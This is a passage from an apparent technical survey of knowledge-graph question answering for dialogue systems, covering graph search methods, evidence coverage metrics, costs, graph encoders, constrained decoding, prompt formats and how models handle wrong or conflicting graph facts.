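$$P(a\mid q,G)=\sum_{z}P(a\mid q,z,G)\,P(z\mid q)$$

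The factor $P(z\mid q)$ is the probability that the model proposes the plan, and $P(a\mid q,z,G)$ is the probability that it gives the answer after reading the paths found with that plan. In practice, the system uses only the three most probable plans. To train the planner, the researchers took questions with known answers, found the shortest paths in Freebase between the entities in each question and its answer, and used the relations on those paths as target plans.

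Removing the plans lowered the system's F1 score on WebQSP from 70.8 to 49.7, and replacing them with randomly chosen paths lowered it to 35.2. Luo and colleagues conclude that random plans are worse than none, which holds on WebQSP but not on CWQ, where random paths scored 37.6 and the version without plans scored 33.8.

A good plan can still lead to several answers. When the model was asked for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, the graph gave two stadiums for the St. Louis Cardinals, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, where the team holds spring training. The model correctly picked Busch Stadium, but both paths had the same relations and nothing in them favoured it, so the choice must have come from the model's parametric knowledge.

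The planner also has to be trained on the graph's relations, so moving it from Freebase to Wikidata requires retraining. It may generate relations that don't exist in the graph. Graph-constrained decoding prevents this by letting the model generate only paths that are in the graph.

### Keeping the best few paths at each step

Think-on-Graph needs no training, because the model looks at the available relations before choosing. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, illustrate it with a question about the majority party in the country where Canberra lies:

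1. The program lists all the relations attached to Canberra. The model keeps the three most promising, "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory.
2. The program lists the relations of these entities. The model keeps "prime minister", which leads from Australia to Anthony Albanese.

After each step, the model checks whether it has enough information to answer. The graph has no relation for a majority party, so a query that relied on one would fail. The model gets the right answer by adding from parametric knowledge that Albanese belongs to the Labor Party. But the triple about Albanese doesn't establish which party has a majority. For example, Julia Gillard, prime minister from 2010 to 2013, led a Labor government that had no majority of its own.

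The number of paths the system keeps, $N$, and the maximum number of steps, $D$, determine the cost. Each step takes up to $N$ model calls to choose relations, $N$ more to choose entities and one to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. With one call for the final answer, the total is at most

$$2ND+D+1$$

which is 22 for the usual setting of $N=D=3$. If the search still hasn't found enough after the last step, the model answers entirely from parametric knowledge. For a system that is supposed to keep to the graph, that is the wrong default, and the builder should replace it with abstention.

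GPT-4 answered 82.6% of WebQSP questions correctly with this search and 67.3% by reasoning alone, but newer work has found weaknesses in the search. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, use the example of asking which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. Their graph contains 97 winners. A search that keeps only three discards the other 94, along with every director who worked only with those 94. Their method chooses which relations to follow and has the database follow them from all 97 actors. It also looks up each director's nationality, whereas a model relying on memory might mistake the British director Tom Hooper for an American.

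Early choices are also hard because the information needed to make them may be further along the path. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight-over-Graph*, give the example of finding which of a singer's songs won a certain award. All the songs look equally relevant at the first step because the award is one link further on. Their method first drops only the triples with very low relevance scores. It then explores several links ahead and uses what it finds to rescore the early choices.

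Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of each answer came from the graph. An answer scored 1 point if it came wholly from the graph, half a point if part of it came from the model's parametric knowledge, and 0 if the graph contributed nothing. On CWQ, using GPT-4.1-mini, Think-on-Graph averaged 0.30. Plan-on-Graph, a related method that divides the question into sub-goals and can backtrack, averaged 0.37. Liu and colleagues' own method averaged 0.69. They designed the measure themselves, and the half point is arbitrary, but the low scores fit the Australian example.

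### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced KG-R1, which trains a single model this way to query a graph over several turns. The reward depends on the final answer and on whether each query was valid.

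Rewarding only the final answer gives the model little guidance. If a search of nine queries ends in a wrong answer, the score doesn't show which query caused the error. Chang, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore also reward individual steps in *GRAIL*. Their agent can explore an entity, choose among the relations it has found, or finish. They found that rewarding steps made the results worse until they removed the detours from their training examples.

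*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a different problem, that an agent can earn the full reward for an answer without finding the evidence for it. Its method, FoG, builds training questions whose evidence is known in advance. (Hong and colleagues also abbreviate their method to FoG, but the name here always means this one.) It starts with a simple question and its triple, then replaces a name in the question with a description. "Which airline has its hub at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport?" could become a question about the airport named after Jomo Kenyatta, then about the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. Each replacement adds the triple that justifies it to the list of evidence. Starting from 20,000 entities, this method produced 6,588 usable questions.

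During training, the agent earns part of its reward for each triple on the list, only in the turn when it first retrieves that triple. When the researchers rewarded every retrieval instead, the share of queries that fetched evidence the agent already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

### Correct, reached and supported answers

Sun, Zhao and colleagues distinguish three things that an evaluation can ask of an answer:

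- It is correct if it matches the reference answer.
- It is reached if the right answer appears among the entities that the graph returned during the search.
- It is supported if the triples retrieved during the search are enough to derive it. More exactly, someone who ran the right query on those triples alone would get the answer.

Evidence coverage measures how much of the known evidence the agent found. If $S$ is the set of supporting triples and $T$ the set of triples that the agent retrieved, then

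$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T\cap S|}{|S|}$$

The researchers tried the airline question on three systems, and all three answered "Kenya Airways". The published searches differ a good deal:

| System | Supporting triples found | Coverage | Correct | Reached | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoG | All four | 4/4 = 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan-on-Graph | Item operated | 1/4 = 0.25 | Yes | Yes | No |
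| Think-on-Graph | Father | 1/4 = 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

Plan-on-Graph looked up who operates the Embraer 195, found Kenya Airways and stopped. Think-on-Graph found Margaret Kenyatta's father, then moved on to irrelevant entities such as Mount Kenya, Stockholm and São Paulo. Kenya Airways never appeared in its paths.

The next table gives averages, in percent, for two sets of questions about Wikidata. WikiWebQuestions contains questions real people asked. GTSQA is harder and includes the supporting triples for each question. The researchers had to reconstruct these triples for WikiWebQuestions with a language model, whose judgements matched human annotators' on 93% of 200 paths.

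| System | WikiWebQuestions: correct | Reached | Coverage | GTSQA: correct | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 71.9 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 25.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | 72.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 51.0 | 37.3 |
| KG-R1 | 73.0 | 82.3 | 74.5 | 47.7 | 61.4 | 54.1 |
| FoG | 76.9 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 50.5 | 65.3 | 58.6 |

FoG and KG-R1 used the same small four-billion-parameter model and the same training data. The reward for evidence accounts for most of FoG's lead in coverage. Without that reward, FoG's coverage fell to 72.9% on WikiWebQuestions and 51.4% on GTSQA, and its accuracy fell by about three points on each.

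FoG's coverage of 58.6% is an average over all questions, not the share of its answers that had full support. An agent that found half the evidence for every question would score 50% without supporting any answer that needed all of it. Coverage can also be too strict, because a question may have a second, equally good set of supporting triples.

On GTSQA, Plan-on-Graph gave more correct answers than it found in the graph, so at least 9% of its correct answers must have come from parametric knowledge. FoG had a larger gap in the opposite direction, with the agent retrieving the right answer from the graph but giving a different one for at least 14.8% of the questions.

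### Why an auditor needs the triples

Someone who audits a dialogue system has to establish why it said something, often without knowing the right answer. In the airline example, Plan-on-Graph's reply also stated whom the airport is named after and that Kenya Airways is based there. Both statements are right, but its search contains no triple for either. A false statement from parametric knowledge would have looked the same, so the auditor would have to research both from scratch.

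Unsupported answers also fail to change when the graph does. If Kenya Airways moved its hub and an editor updated the graph, a system that never looked up the hub would keep giving the old answer.

For a system that separates facts from disputes, the triples matter even more, because the label "disputed claim" is attached to a statement in the graph. Suppose a user asks which country, by today's borders, Jacques Balmat and Michel Paccard were in when they completed the first ascent of Mont Blanc. An agent might find the ascent in the graph and add "France" from parametric knowledge. A test with France as its reference answer would mark this correct, even though the agent never retrieved the claim about the summit and so never received the label.

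An answer supported by the graph can still be false. The aircraft that FoG found for Kenya Airways include the Boeing 767, which the airline retired about a decade ago, and the Embraer 195, which may well be wrong because the airline's Embraers are generally listed as the 190. But because FoG retrieved the Embraer triple, an auditor can see exactly which statement to check. Sun, Xu and colleagues make the same case for Think-on-Graph with a baseball question, where the path led to an outdated triple with a stadium's former name.

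### Cost, delay and traceability

Yuan and colleagues ran several methods on WebQSP and calculated their costs at February 2026 rates. The query generators in the table are two earlier systems, MemQ and ChatKBQA.

| Method | Model calls per question | Cost of 10,000 questions | Correct (%) | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query generators | 1 | $0.21–0.46 | 86–89 | The query and its results |
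| Reasoning on Graphs | 2 | $0.45 | 86 | The plans and the paths found |
| Plan-on-Graph | 7.6 | $8.07 | 83 | The paths explored |
| Think-on-Graph | 10.9 | $19.35 | 77 | The paths kept at each step |
| RouterKGQA | 1.15 | $0.57 | 91 | The query and any repaired path |

An answer counted as correct here if any part of it was right, which is a lenient standard. Think-on-Graph used 14 times as many tokens as Reasoning on Graphs, and its model also cost more per token, so it was 43 times as expensive. The number of calls depends heavily on the set-up. For Think-on-Graph on the same questions, Liu and colleagues counted 7.8 calls and Hong and colleagues counted 15.9.

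The table leaves out the training that some methods need. The query generators and Reasoning on Graphs use models trained on thousands of questions about this particular graph, whereas Think-on-Graph works on a new graph immediately. FoG also needs training, but some of it carries over to other graphs. After training on Wikidata, it answered 77.2% of the WebQSP questions on Freebase, a graph it had not been trained on.

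Delay depends on how many calls must run one after another. A generated query needs one call and one database request. Think-on-Graph can make several of its choices within a step at the same time, so eleven calls needn't take eleven times as long as one. FoG works strictly in sequence, with up to ten turns, and took nine for the airline question. That delay may be acceptable in a written chat, but the user would notice it in a spoken conversation.

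A generated query is also the easiest to trace if it returns more than the answer. The airline query returns only "Kenya Airways". If it also returned `?father` and `?airport`, the system could store the whole chain. SPARQL's CONSTRUCT queries can return the matching triples. The builder can automatically extend every query to return each statement's source and dispute label, so that retrieving them doesn't depend on the model's choices.

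This is a reason to try a query first and search only when it fails, as RouterKGQA does. On WebQSP, the combination had an F1 score of 86.4, compared with 70.7 when the system searched for every question. But RouterKGQA searches only if the first chain of relations finds nothing. If a wrong relation leads to the wrong airline, the system doesn't search, and it gives the user the wrong answer.

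## Getting the model to use the facts it is given

A system can retrieve the right triple and still give the wrong answer, as FoG's agent sometimes did. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaiane, 2025) reports the same problem in dialogue, where models often fall back on parametric knowledge even when they receive a flawlessly retrieved subgraph.

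A builder can give the model the facts as text in the prompt or as vectors from a trained encoder, or use the facts to limit which words the model may write next.

### Triples as text

The simplest method is to write the triples out and put them in the prompt with the conversation. This works with any language model, and a person can read exactly what the model received. Sources and dispute labels can go into the same list. The main drawback is that every triple adds tokens to the prompt.

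A model can misread triples if the prompt doesn't explain their notation. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-5 mini triples that marked the head, relation and tail with the letters H, R and T, without explaining the letters. When one triple recorded a date for the asteroid 66063 1998 RO1, the model wrote about a "resource H" that originated in 1998. Explaining the markers in the prompt eliminated such errors.

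### Vectors from a graph encoder

A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, so a program can also insert a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. G-Retriever uses this to give the model a summary of the whole subgraph:

1. A sentence encoder turns the text of each entity and relation into a vector.
2. A graph encoder, which is a small neural network, updates each entity's vector using those of its neighbours. Bryan Singer's vector would then also reflect the films linked to him.
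3. The system averages the entity vectors into one.
4. Another small network, the projector, converts the average into the form of the language model's own token vectors. The result is the graph token.

The model receives the graph token first, then the same subgraph as text, then the question. Training adjusts the encoder and projector but leaves the language model unchanged.

On WebQSP, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 54.6% without the graph encoder and to 57.0% without the text. He and colleagues concluded that the vector and the text complement each other. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, tested this and found that the graph tokens for different questions were almost identical. Their average cosine on WebQSP was 0.996, just below the maximum of 1. The researchers then changed what the model received:

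| What the model received with the question | Correct on WebQSP (%) |
|---|---|
| Graph token and text | 70.3 |
| Token from a different graph, and the right text | 69.8 |
| Trained vector that never depended on a graph, and the right text | 71.3 |
| Graph token without text | 41.3 |

The facts therefore came from the text. Replacing the token with zeros still lowered scores by at least 60 points across the three datasets that He and colleagues tested, but the token worked as a soft prompt, a trained vector that acts like a standing instruction and is the same for every question. Their version without the encoder also used a differently trained soft prompt, so its lower score doesn't show that the encoder supplied facts.

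Di Francesco and colleagues found nearly identical tokens in several later methods too. They link the problem to the projector, which removes most of the differences between graphs, and to training that rewards only the final answer. Their modified version produces distinct tokens, with mixed results. With Llama 2, it scored 69.9% on WebQSP, about the same as before. On questions about objects in images, the model did use information from the new tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.4% to 72.5%. With a smaller Qwen model, accuracy on WebQSP rose from 57.1% to 65.8%. So an encoder can provide useful information, but a good score doesn't prove that it does. Chen and colleagues' dialogue system also used a graph encoder, and replacing the encoder's output with a fixed vector would be a useful control.

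In one example from He and colleagues, a system that received only a graph vector, without the text, answered that a deer was in the bushes, when the graph recorded an elephant. The researchers checked 100 answers from this system and 100 from G-Retriever. Every entity and link cited existed in the graph in 8% of the vector-only system's answers, compared with 62% of G-Retriever's.

Pirrò (2026), in *The Graph Language*, avoids invented entities by having a classifier pick the answer from the entities in the subgraph. The language model receives the question and several graph vectors, but no triples as text. The output is only an entity's name, so a dialogue system would need another step to write the reply.

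Even if encoders improve, dispute labels should go in the text, because an auditor can't tell from a vector whether the model received the label "disputed claim".

### Allowing only paths that exist in the graph

Triples in the prompt make some words more probable, but the model can still write anything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, restrict the words themselves. A program collects every path of up to two steps from the entities in the question and writes each one out as text. It stores these texts in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch until they differ. While the model writes a path, the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token $x_t$ by

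$$C(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\begin{cases}1&\text{if some stored path begins with }x_1\ldots x_t\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks "Who directed X-Men 2?" and the tree contains three paths:

```
X-Men 2 →
├── directed by → Bryan Singer
└── cast member →
    ├── Patrick Stewart
    └── Hugh Jackman
```

For simplicity, each word counts as one token. After "X-Men 2 → directed by →", the model might give "Patrick" a probability of 0.6 and "Bryan" 0.3. Without the tree, it would probably name Patrick Stewart as the director, the same error as in Ji and colleagues' example. But no stored path continues with "Patrick" here, so the software sets that word's probability to zero and the model writes "Bryan".

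The tree doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong relation. When asked for the director, the model can follow "X-Men 2 →" with either "directed" or "cast". If it chooses "cast", it can go on to write "X-Men 2 → cast member → Patrick Stewart", which is in the graph but is the wrong answer. If the graph had no triple for the director, the tree would contain only wrong answers and the model would have to pick one. A builder should therefore add an entry meaning "no suitable path" so that the model can abstain.

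A real path can also reach the right answer without justifying it. When asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the system followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but the path shows only that they have a child together. Ferguson also has children from an earlier marriage, and the same two relations could lead through them to his former wife.

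In the full system, a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten paths, each with a proposed answer, and ChatGPT used these to produce the final answers. At least one final answer was right for 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues report that 100% of the paths were real, but they counted only paths that came with correct answers. On CWQ, removing the constraint hardly changed accuracy, but only 48.1% of the correct answers then had a real path. In one such case, the model correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, although its path gave his birthplace as Tampa.

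Real paths often led to wrong answers. Without ChatGPT, only 32.8% of the trained model's answers on CWQ were right. ChatGPT's selection raised this to 61.1%. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tree and the same help from ChatGPT, reached a right answer for only 28% of WebQSP questions. The constraint guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but the model needs training to choose a relevant one.

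The constraint applies only to the path. The model and ChatGPT both write their answers freely, so the sentence the user reads can still contradict the graph. The method also requires control over token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide.

For disputed claims, the builder can include the dispute label in the path, as in "Mont Blanc summit → country, claimed by France and disputed by Italy → France". The model then can't write the path to France without also writing that Italy disputes the claim.

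### Which choices in the prompt matter

Most builders will put the triples in the prompt and must then decide how many to include, in what order and in what format. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested these choices on six models in 16 experiments with 30,841 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

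Canedo took 125 questions about Wikidata that came with correct SPARQL queries, and used those queries rather than a retriever to find each answer path. The standard subgraph had 50 triples, including the path and other true facts about nearby entities. The F1 score measured how closely the words of an answer matched the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most experiments used a strict prompt, which told the model to answer using only the provided facts. A permissive prompt let it add its own knowledge.

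| Change to the triples | Result (F1) |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole subgraph with another question's, strict prompt | From 0.579 to 0.005 |
| The same, permissive prompt | From 0.627 to 0.231 |
| Keep the path but replace all other triples with unrelated ones | +0.003 |
| Put the path's triples first instead of in random order | +0.006 |
| Increase the subgraph from 50 to 200 triples | +0.007 |
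| Best of seven formats minus the worst, one-step questions | 0.234 |
| Best of seven formats minus the worst, three-step questions | 0.036 |

Losing the answer path was by far the most damaging change. Under the permissive prompt, the remaining score of 0.231 came from parametric knowledge. On questions the models could not answer without a graph, they scored only 0.006 with the wrong subgraph.

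Unrelated triples did almost no harm while the path was present, even on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided (a change of +0.015, with a confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.066). This doesn't contradict the KAPING tests, in which ten random triples lowered GPT-3's accuracy, because those triples usually replaced the answer. But Canedo's test was fairly mild, since the path still made up 23 of the 50 triples on average. It also included only four of the six models. The unrelated triples slightly lowered the share of cited triples that were really in the subgraph, from 0.914 to 0.888.

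Format mattered for one-step questions, probably because of how the relations were named. The two worst formats identified relations only by Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received". The five formats with readable names, which included plain sentences and tables, differed by at most 0.021. Earlier studies disagreed about whether to turn triples into sentences. Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, found that models did better with unordered triples than with fluent text. Walker, Ultes and Lison (2025), in *Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction*, found that people rated a robot's replies as more factual when the system first turned the triples into sentences, though those ratings measure how factual a reply seems, not whether it is true. For current models,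 a builder can probably use either format, as long as the relations have readable names.

The results for harder questions are weaker evidence. The questions with one or two steps all came from one benchmark and those with three or more from another, so the number of steps is not the only difference. The subgraphs contained every reference answer for 76 of the 82 easier questions, but for only 16 of the 43 harder ones. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the subgraph was about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Changing the order or format of the facts can't help if the answer is missing, and this may be the only reason some of the differences on harder questions were small.

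Canedo also tested some common prompting advice. Asking for the supporting triples before the answer improved the citations by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021. Telling the models to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions with two to four steps. The models scored 0.520 when given the correct triples one step at a time and 0.578 when given the full subgraph.

### What "use only the provided facts" does

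Canedo also gave the models the strict prompt with the line "No facts are available" in place of the triples, and they scored an F1 of 0.035. With a plain instruction to answer to the best of their knowledge, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. The strict instruction therefore stopped the models from giving many correct answers they could otherwise give.

The builder of a system that is supposed to answer only from the graph wants it to abstain when retrieval finds nothing. However, F1 gives a low score to both a refusal and a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the models abstained.

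The instruction also led to a false result in Canedo's first analysis, which compared models that had the correct subgraph and the strict prompt with models that had no facts and the plain prompt. The values in the table's last row follow from differences that Canedo reports.

| Prompt and facts | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, correct subgraph | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
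| Strict prompt, no facts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Plain prompt, no facts | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The first two rows have the same instruction, and comparing them shows a gain from the graph at one, two and three steps. There were only 12 questions with four steps, too few to establish a gain. Canedo withdrew an earlier conclusion, based on comparing the first and last rows, that the graph harms answers to questions with three or four steps. Those rows differed in both their facts and their instructions, since only the models without a graph were free to use parametric knowledge.

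The corrected comparison measures only the graph's benefit to a model that is not allowed to answer from memory, which is much larger than the benefit to a model that is. With the permissive prompt and the correct subgraph, the models scored 0.43 on the four-step questions, still below the 0.55 for the plain prompt without facts. This comparison also involves different prompts, and only four of the 12 subgraphs contained the answer, so it is still unclear whether a graph can make a model's answers worse.

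Canedo could not determine whether the strict instruction lowers F1 when the facts are correct. The strict prompt required a fixed answer format, but the permissive one allowed free text, which the scoring program often failed to read. On the same answers, the strict prompt scored 0.045 lower in F1 than the permissive one when a backup method was used to read free text, and 0.039 higher without it.

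### Whether models use the relations

A reply can mention the right entities and still get the relation between them wrong. In *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*, Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026) tested how much the relation affects replies in dialogue. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all older than those in Canedo's experiments. The conversations came from OpenDialKG (3,216 test turns) and WoW-KG (778 turns), a new dataset that adds Wikidata triples to conversations about Wikipedia topics.

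Each model continued the same conversation with three versions of the knowledge:

- **Intact:** Iron Man, starred actor, Robert Downey Jr.
- **Shuffled:** Iron Man, written by, Robert Downey Jr.
- **Removed:** Iron Man, Robert Downey Jr.

To compare two replies, Okonkwo and Arpinar used ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording. If the replies have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has length $L$, ROUGE-L in its usual form is $2L/(m+n)$. The relation sensitivity score is the difference in wording after shuffling:

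$$\text{score}=1-\text{ROUGE-L}(\text{intact},\text{shuffled})$$

The ratio compares this with the difference after removal:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1-\text{ROUGE-L}(\text{intact},\text{shuffled})}{1-\text{ROUGE-L}(\text{intact},\text{removed})}$$

The ratio is the change in wording from shuffling divided by the change from removal, so changes of 0.45 and 0.50 would give a ratio of 0.9. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Okonkwo and Arpinar conclude that the models mostly use the entities and that a correct relation adds almost nothing.

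The ratio doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A model that took "written by" literally would change its reply a lot, raising the ratio. A model that ignored relations would give similar replies in all three versions, so both differences would be small, but their ratio could still be close to 1. Okonkwo and Arpinar first expect a model that uses relations to give different replies after shuffling, but later treat a ratio near zero as the sign of such a model.

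Overlap of wording is also a poor measure of meaning. "Robert Downey Jr. starred in Iron Man" and "Robert Downey Jr. wrote Iron Man" mean different things, but they share five words in order, so the score is only 0.23. "The lead in Iron Man was Robert Downey Jr." means almost the same as the first sentence, but that pair scores 0.63.

Changing the relation in a triple affected the reply in some examples but not in others. For the novel Blood Promise, the researchers changed "has genre" to "starred actors" in a triple that ended in "young-adult fiction", and the reply stayed the same word for word. That may mean that the model ignored the relation, or that it disregarded a triple that made no sense. For the film The Apostle, they changed "written by" to "sport played", and the reply moved from Robert Duvall's writing to baseball-related roles, so the relation clearly had an effect there.

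Three people also judged GPT-4o's replies for 100 turns without knowing which triple each reply was based on. They preferred the reply based on the intact triple in 53% of cases and the one based on the shuffled triple in 8%, so the correct relation often made a difference. In 58% of cases they couldn't tell which reply came from the shuffled triple. This figure was 95% when the score was zero, but a score of zero means the replies had practically identical wording.

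A wrong relation often seems to have no visible effect on a reply about well-known entities. A better test would use facts that the models can't have learned in training and questions whose answers depend on the relation, and would check the claims in the replies. Sheikhi and colleagues come closer to this with entity anonymization, which hides the entities' names so that the model can't easily rely on what it remembers about them. They report that replies then keep more closely to the graph.

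### More triples, more omissions

Putting several triples into words is a different task from finding one answer among 200 triples. Priyanka and colleagues tested it on 1,862 small graphs with up to seven triples each. They compared four recent models, given instructions and three examples, with two models they had trained for the task, one of which was T5-large, an older Google model.

Two other language models judged the texts. The table shows the stricter judge's results for graphs with one, three and five triples. An "error" here is an unsupported fact, a wrong name or value, or a wrong relation.

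| Model | Texts with an error (%): 1 / 3 / 5 triples | Texts missing a triple (%): 1 / 3 / 5 triples |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large (trained) | 4.6 / 21.5 / 30.9 | 0.9 / 13.2 / 34.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 / 6.0 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.8 / 6.4 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 3.7 / 12.4 / 13.2 | 0.4 / 5.2 / 6.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7 / 10.1 / 11.3 | 0.2 / 2.6 / 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.6 / 10.6 / 12.5 | 0.0 / 4.1 / 6.8 |

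The recent models did much better than T5-large, but a human check of 110 graphs casts doubt on their error figures. The checkers found problems in nine of Nemotron's texts, all plausible additions that the graph did not support. The stricter judge flagged six of Nemotron's texts and was right about only one. Across Nemotron and T5-large, the two judges caught one of twelve such additions. They were much better at detecting missing triples, so the right-hand column is more reliable.

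Some additions come from small changes to a relation. In the full set of texts, "language" became "official language", and "largest city" became "county seat". Both sound natural, but a country's language may not be official, and a county's largest city may not be its seat.

Omissions matter most when one triple qualifies another, as when France's claim to Mont Blanc's summit and Italy's objection are separate triples. When given five triples, the recent models omitted something in 5% to 7% of texts according to the stricter judge, and in 1% to 3% according to the other. A builder can reduce this risk by putting the claim and the objection in a single record in the prompt and asking the model to state only the few facts that answer the user's question.

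## When the graph is wrong, incomplete or tampered with

A model that follows its graph faithfully also repeats the graph's errors. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave a model Wikidata facts that they had altered to list Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*, James Watson's account of the discovery of DNA's structure. The model answered that Lenin wrote the book. But when they first had the model write down what it knew, it named Watson.

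This is a knowledge conflict, and the system needs a way to settle it. It differs from the dispute over Mont Blanc's summit because a language model is not a competent source, so its disagreement with the graph doesn't make an undisputed fact disputed. The methods below are designed to find one right answer, and nobody has established one for a disputed claim. If the graph labels a claim as disputed, the system should report both positions, regardless of which one the model would give by itself.

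### How often models follow a wrong graph

In *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro replaced the answers to WebQSP questions with false ones throughout each question's graph. Two versions of GPT-4.1 then answered the questions from paths found by Reasoning on Graphs or Graph-constrained Reasoning. When a model could answer correctly without the graph, it switched to the false answer in 46% to 76% of cases, excluding a variant that used meaningless strings as the false answers.

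Models also failed in the opposite way. When a model was wrong without the graph and then received a correct path, it stayed wrong in 11% to 24% of cases. That range is probably too high. Dell'Oro inspected 100 of the unaided answers marked wrong and found 44 acceptable, because the reference answers were incomplete or outdated. The larger of the two models also answered only 86 questions.

Studies of this behaviour disagree a good deal, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes to differences in the tests. When the only source models see is a fluent passage that contradicts what they learned in training, they adopt it about 96% of the time. They behave differently when the prompt also brings up what they learned, or specifies which source to follow.

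### Three fixed rules

The simplest rule is to trust the graph, and a builder applies it by telling the model to use only the provided facts.

A second rule is to amplify the graph's effect, which is what contrastive decoding does. For each token, the software runs the model with and without the retrieved facts, and favours the tokens that the facts make more probable. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced a version known as context-aware decoding (CAD). It gives each possible token $w$ the score

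$$\text{score}(w)=(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{with}}(w)-\alpha\log p_{\text{without}}(w)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more amplification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false triple about The Double Helix raises the probability of "Lenin" from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of "Watson" from 0.9 to 0.6. The model would still most likely write "Watson". With $\alpha=1$, the two names get weights of $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$ and $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$, so "Lenin" now has a probability of 80%.

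*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another weakness of the formula. If a token's probability without the facts is tiny, dividing by it can promote the token even when it is also implausible with the facts. The software therefore has to choose only among reasonably probable tokens.

*AdaCAD* (2024) automatically sets $\alpha$ to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. The more the facts change the model's prediction, the more AdaCAD amplifies their effect.

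The third rule is to trust the model. GenRead, for example, has the model write its own background text and answer from that instead of from retrieved facts. Astute RAG uses retrieved facts but weighs them against statements the model generates from its parametric knowledge.

### Why no fixed rule is best for every graph

To compare such rules, Pham and Tran built a benchmark named GRACE from questions about Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of the same subgraph, so any change in a method's score must come from the graph. For "Who is the writer of The Double Helix?" the versions look like this:

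| Version | What the subgraph gives as the author |
|---|---|
| Clean | James Watson |
| Broken | Nothing, because the triple is missing |
| Wrong branch | Vladimir Lenin |
| Competing | Both James Watson and Vladimir Lenin |

A method's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero.

Now let $\pi$ be the share of questions for which the graph's answer is right. A fixed rule treats the same question and subgraph in the same way wherever a builder uses it. If it scores $S(1)$ when the graph is right and $S(0)$ when it is wrong, its overall score is therefore

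$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

which is a straight line. The lines for two methods, using their scores with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the clean and wrong-branch versions, give these values:

| Method | $\pi=0.2$ | $\pi=0.5$ | $\pi=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | −37.0 | 3.3 | 43.6 |
| Astute RAG | 1.3 | 15.9 | 30.4 |

The plain reader is a single prompt that includes the facts and tells the model to treat neither them nor its own knowledge as automatically authoritative. It outperforms Astute RAG only if the graph is right for more than about 65% of questions. A builder who knows $\pi$ can choose the best rule each time and follow the upper edge of all the lines. This edge is a convex curve that a single line can touch but never rise above.

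The proof assumes that graphs differ only in how often they are right. If one graph's errors are subtler than another's, $S(0)$ changes as well. The proof also doesn't show how much a fixed rule loses. A rule that could always recognise a false triple would get the highest possible score at every $\pi$. Existing rules score far below that. Every method in the test that read the facts, apart from Astute RAG, scored between −57 and −74 on the wrong-branch version with Qwen.

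### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

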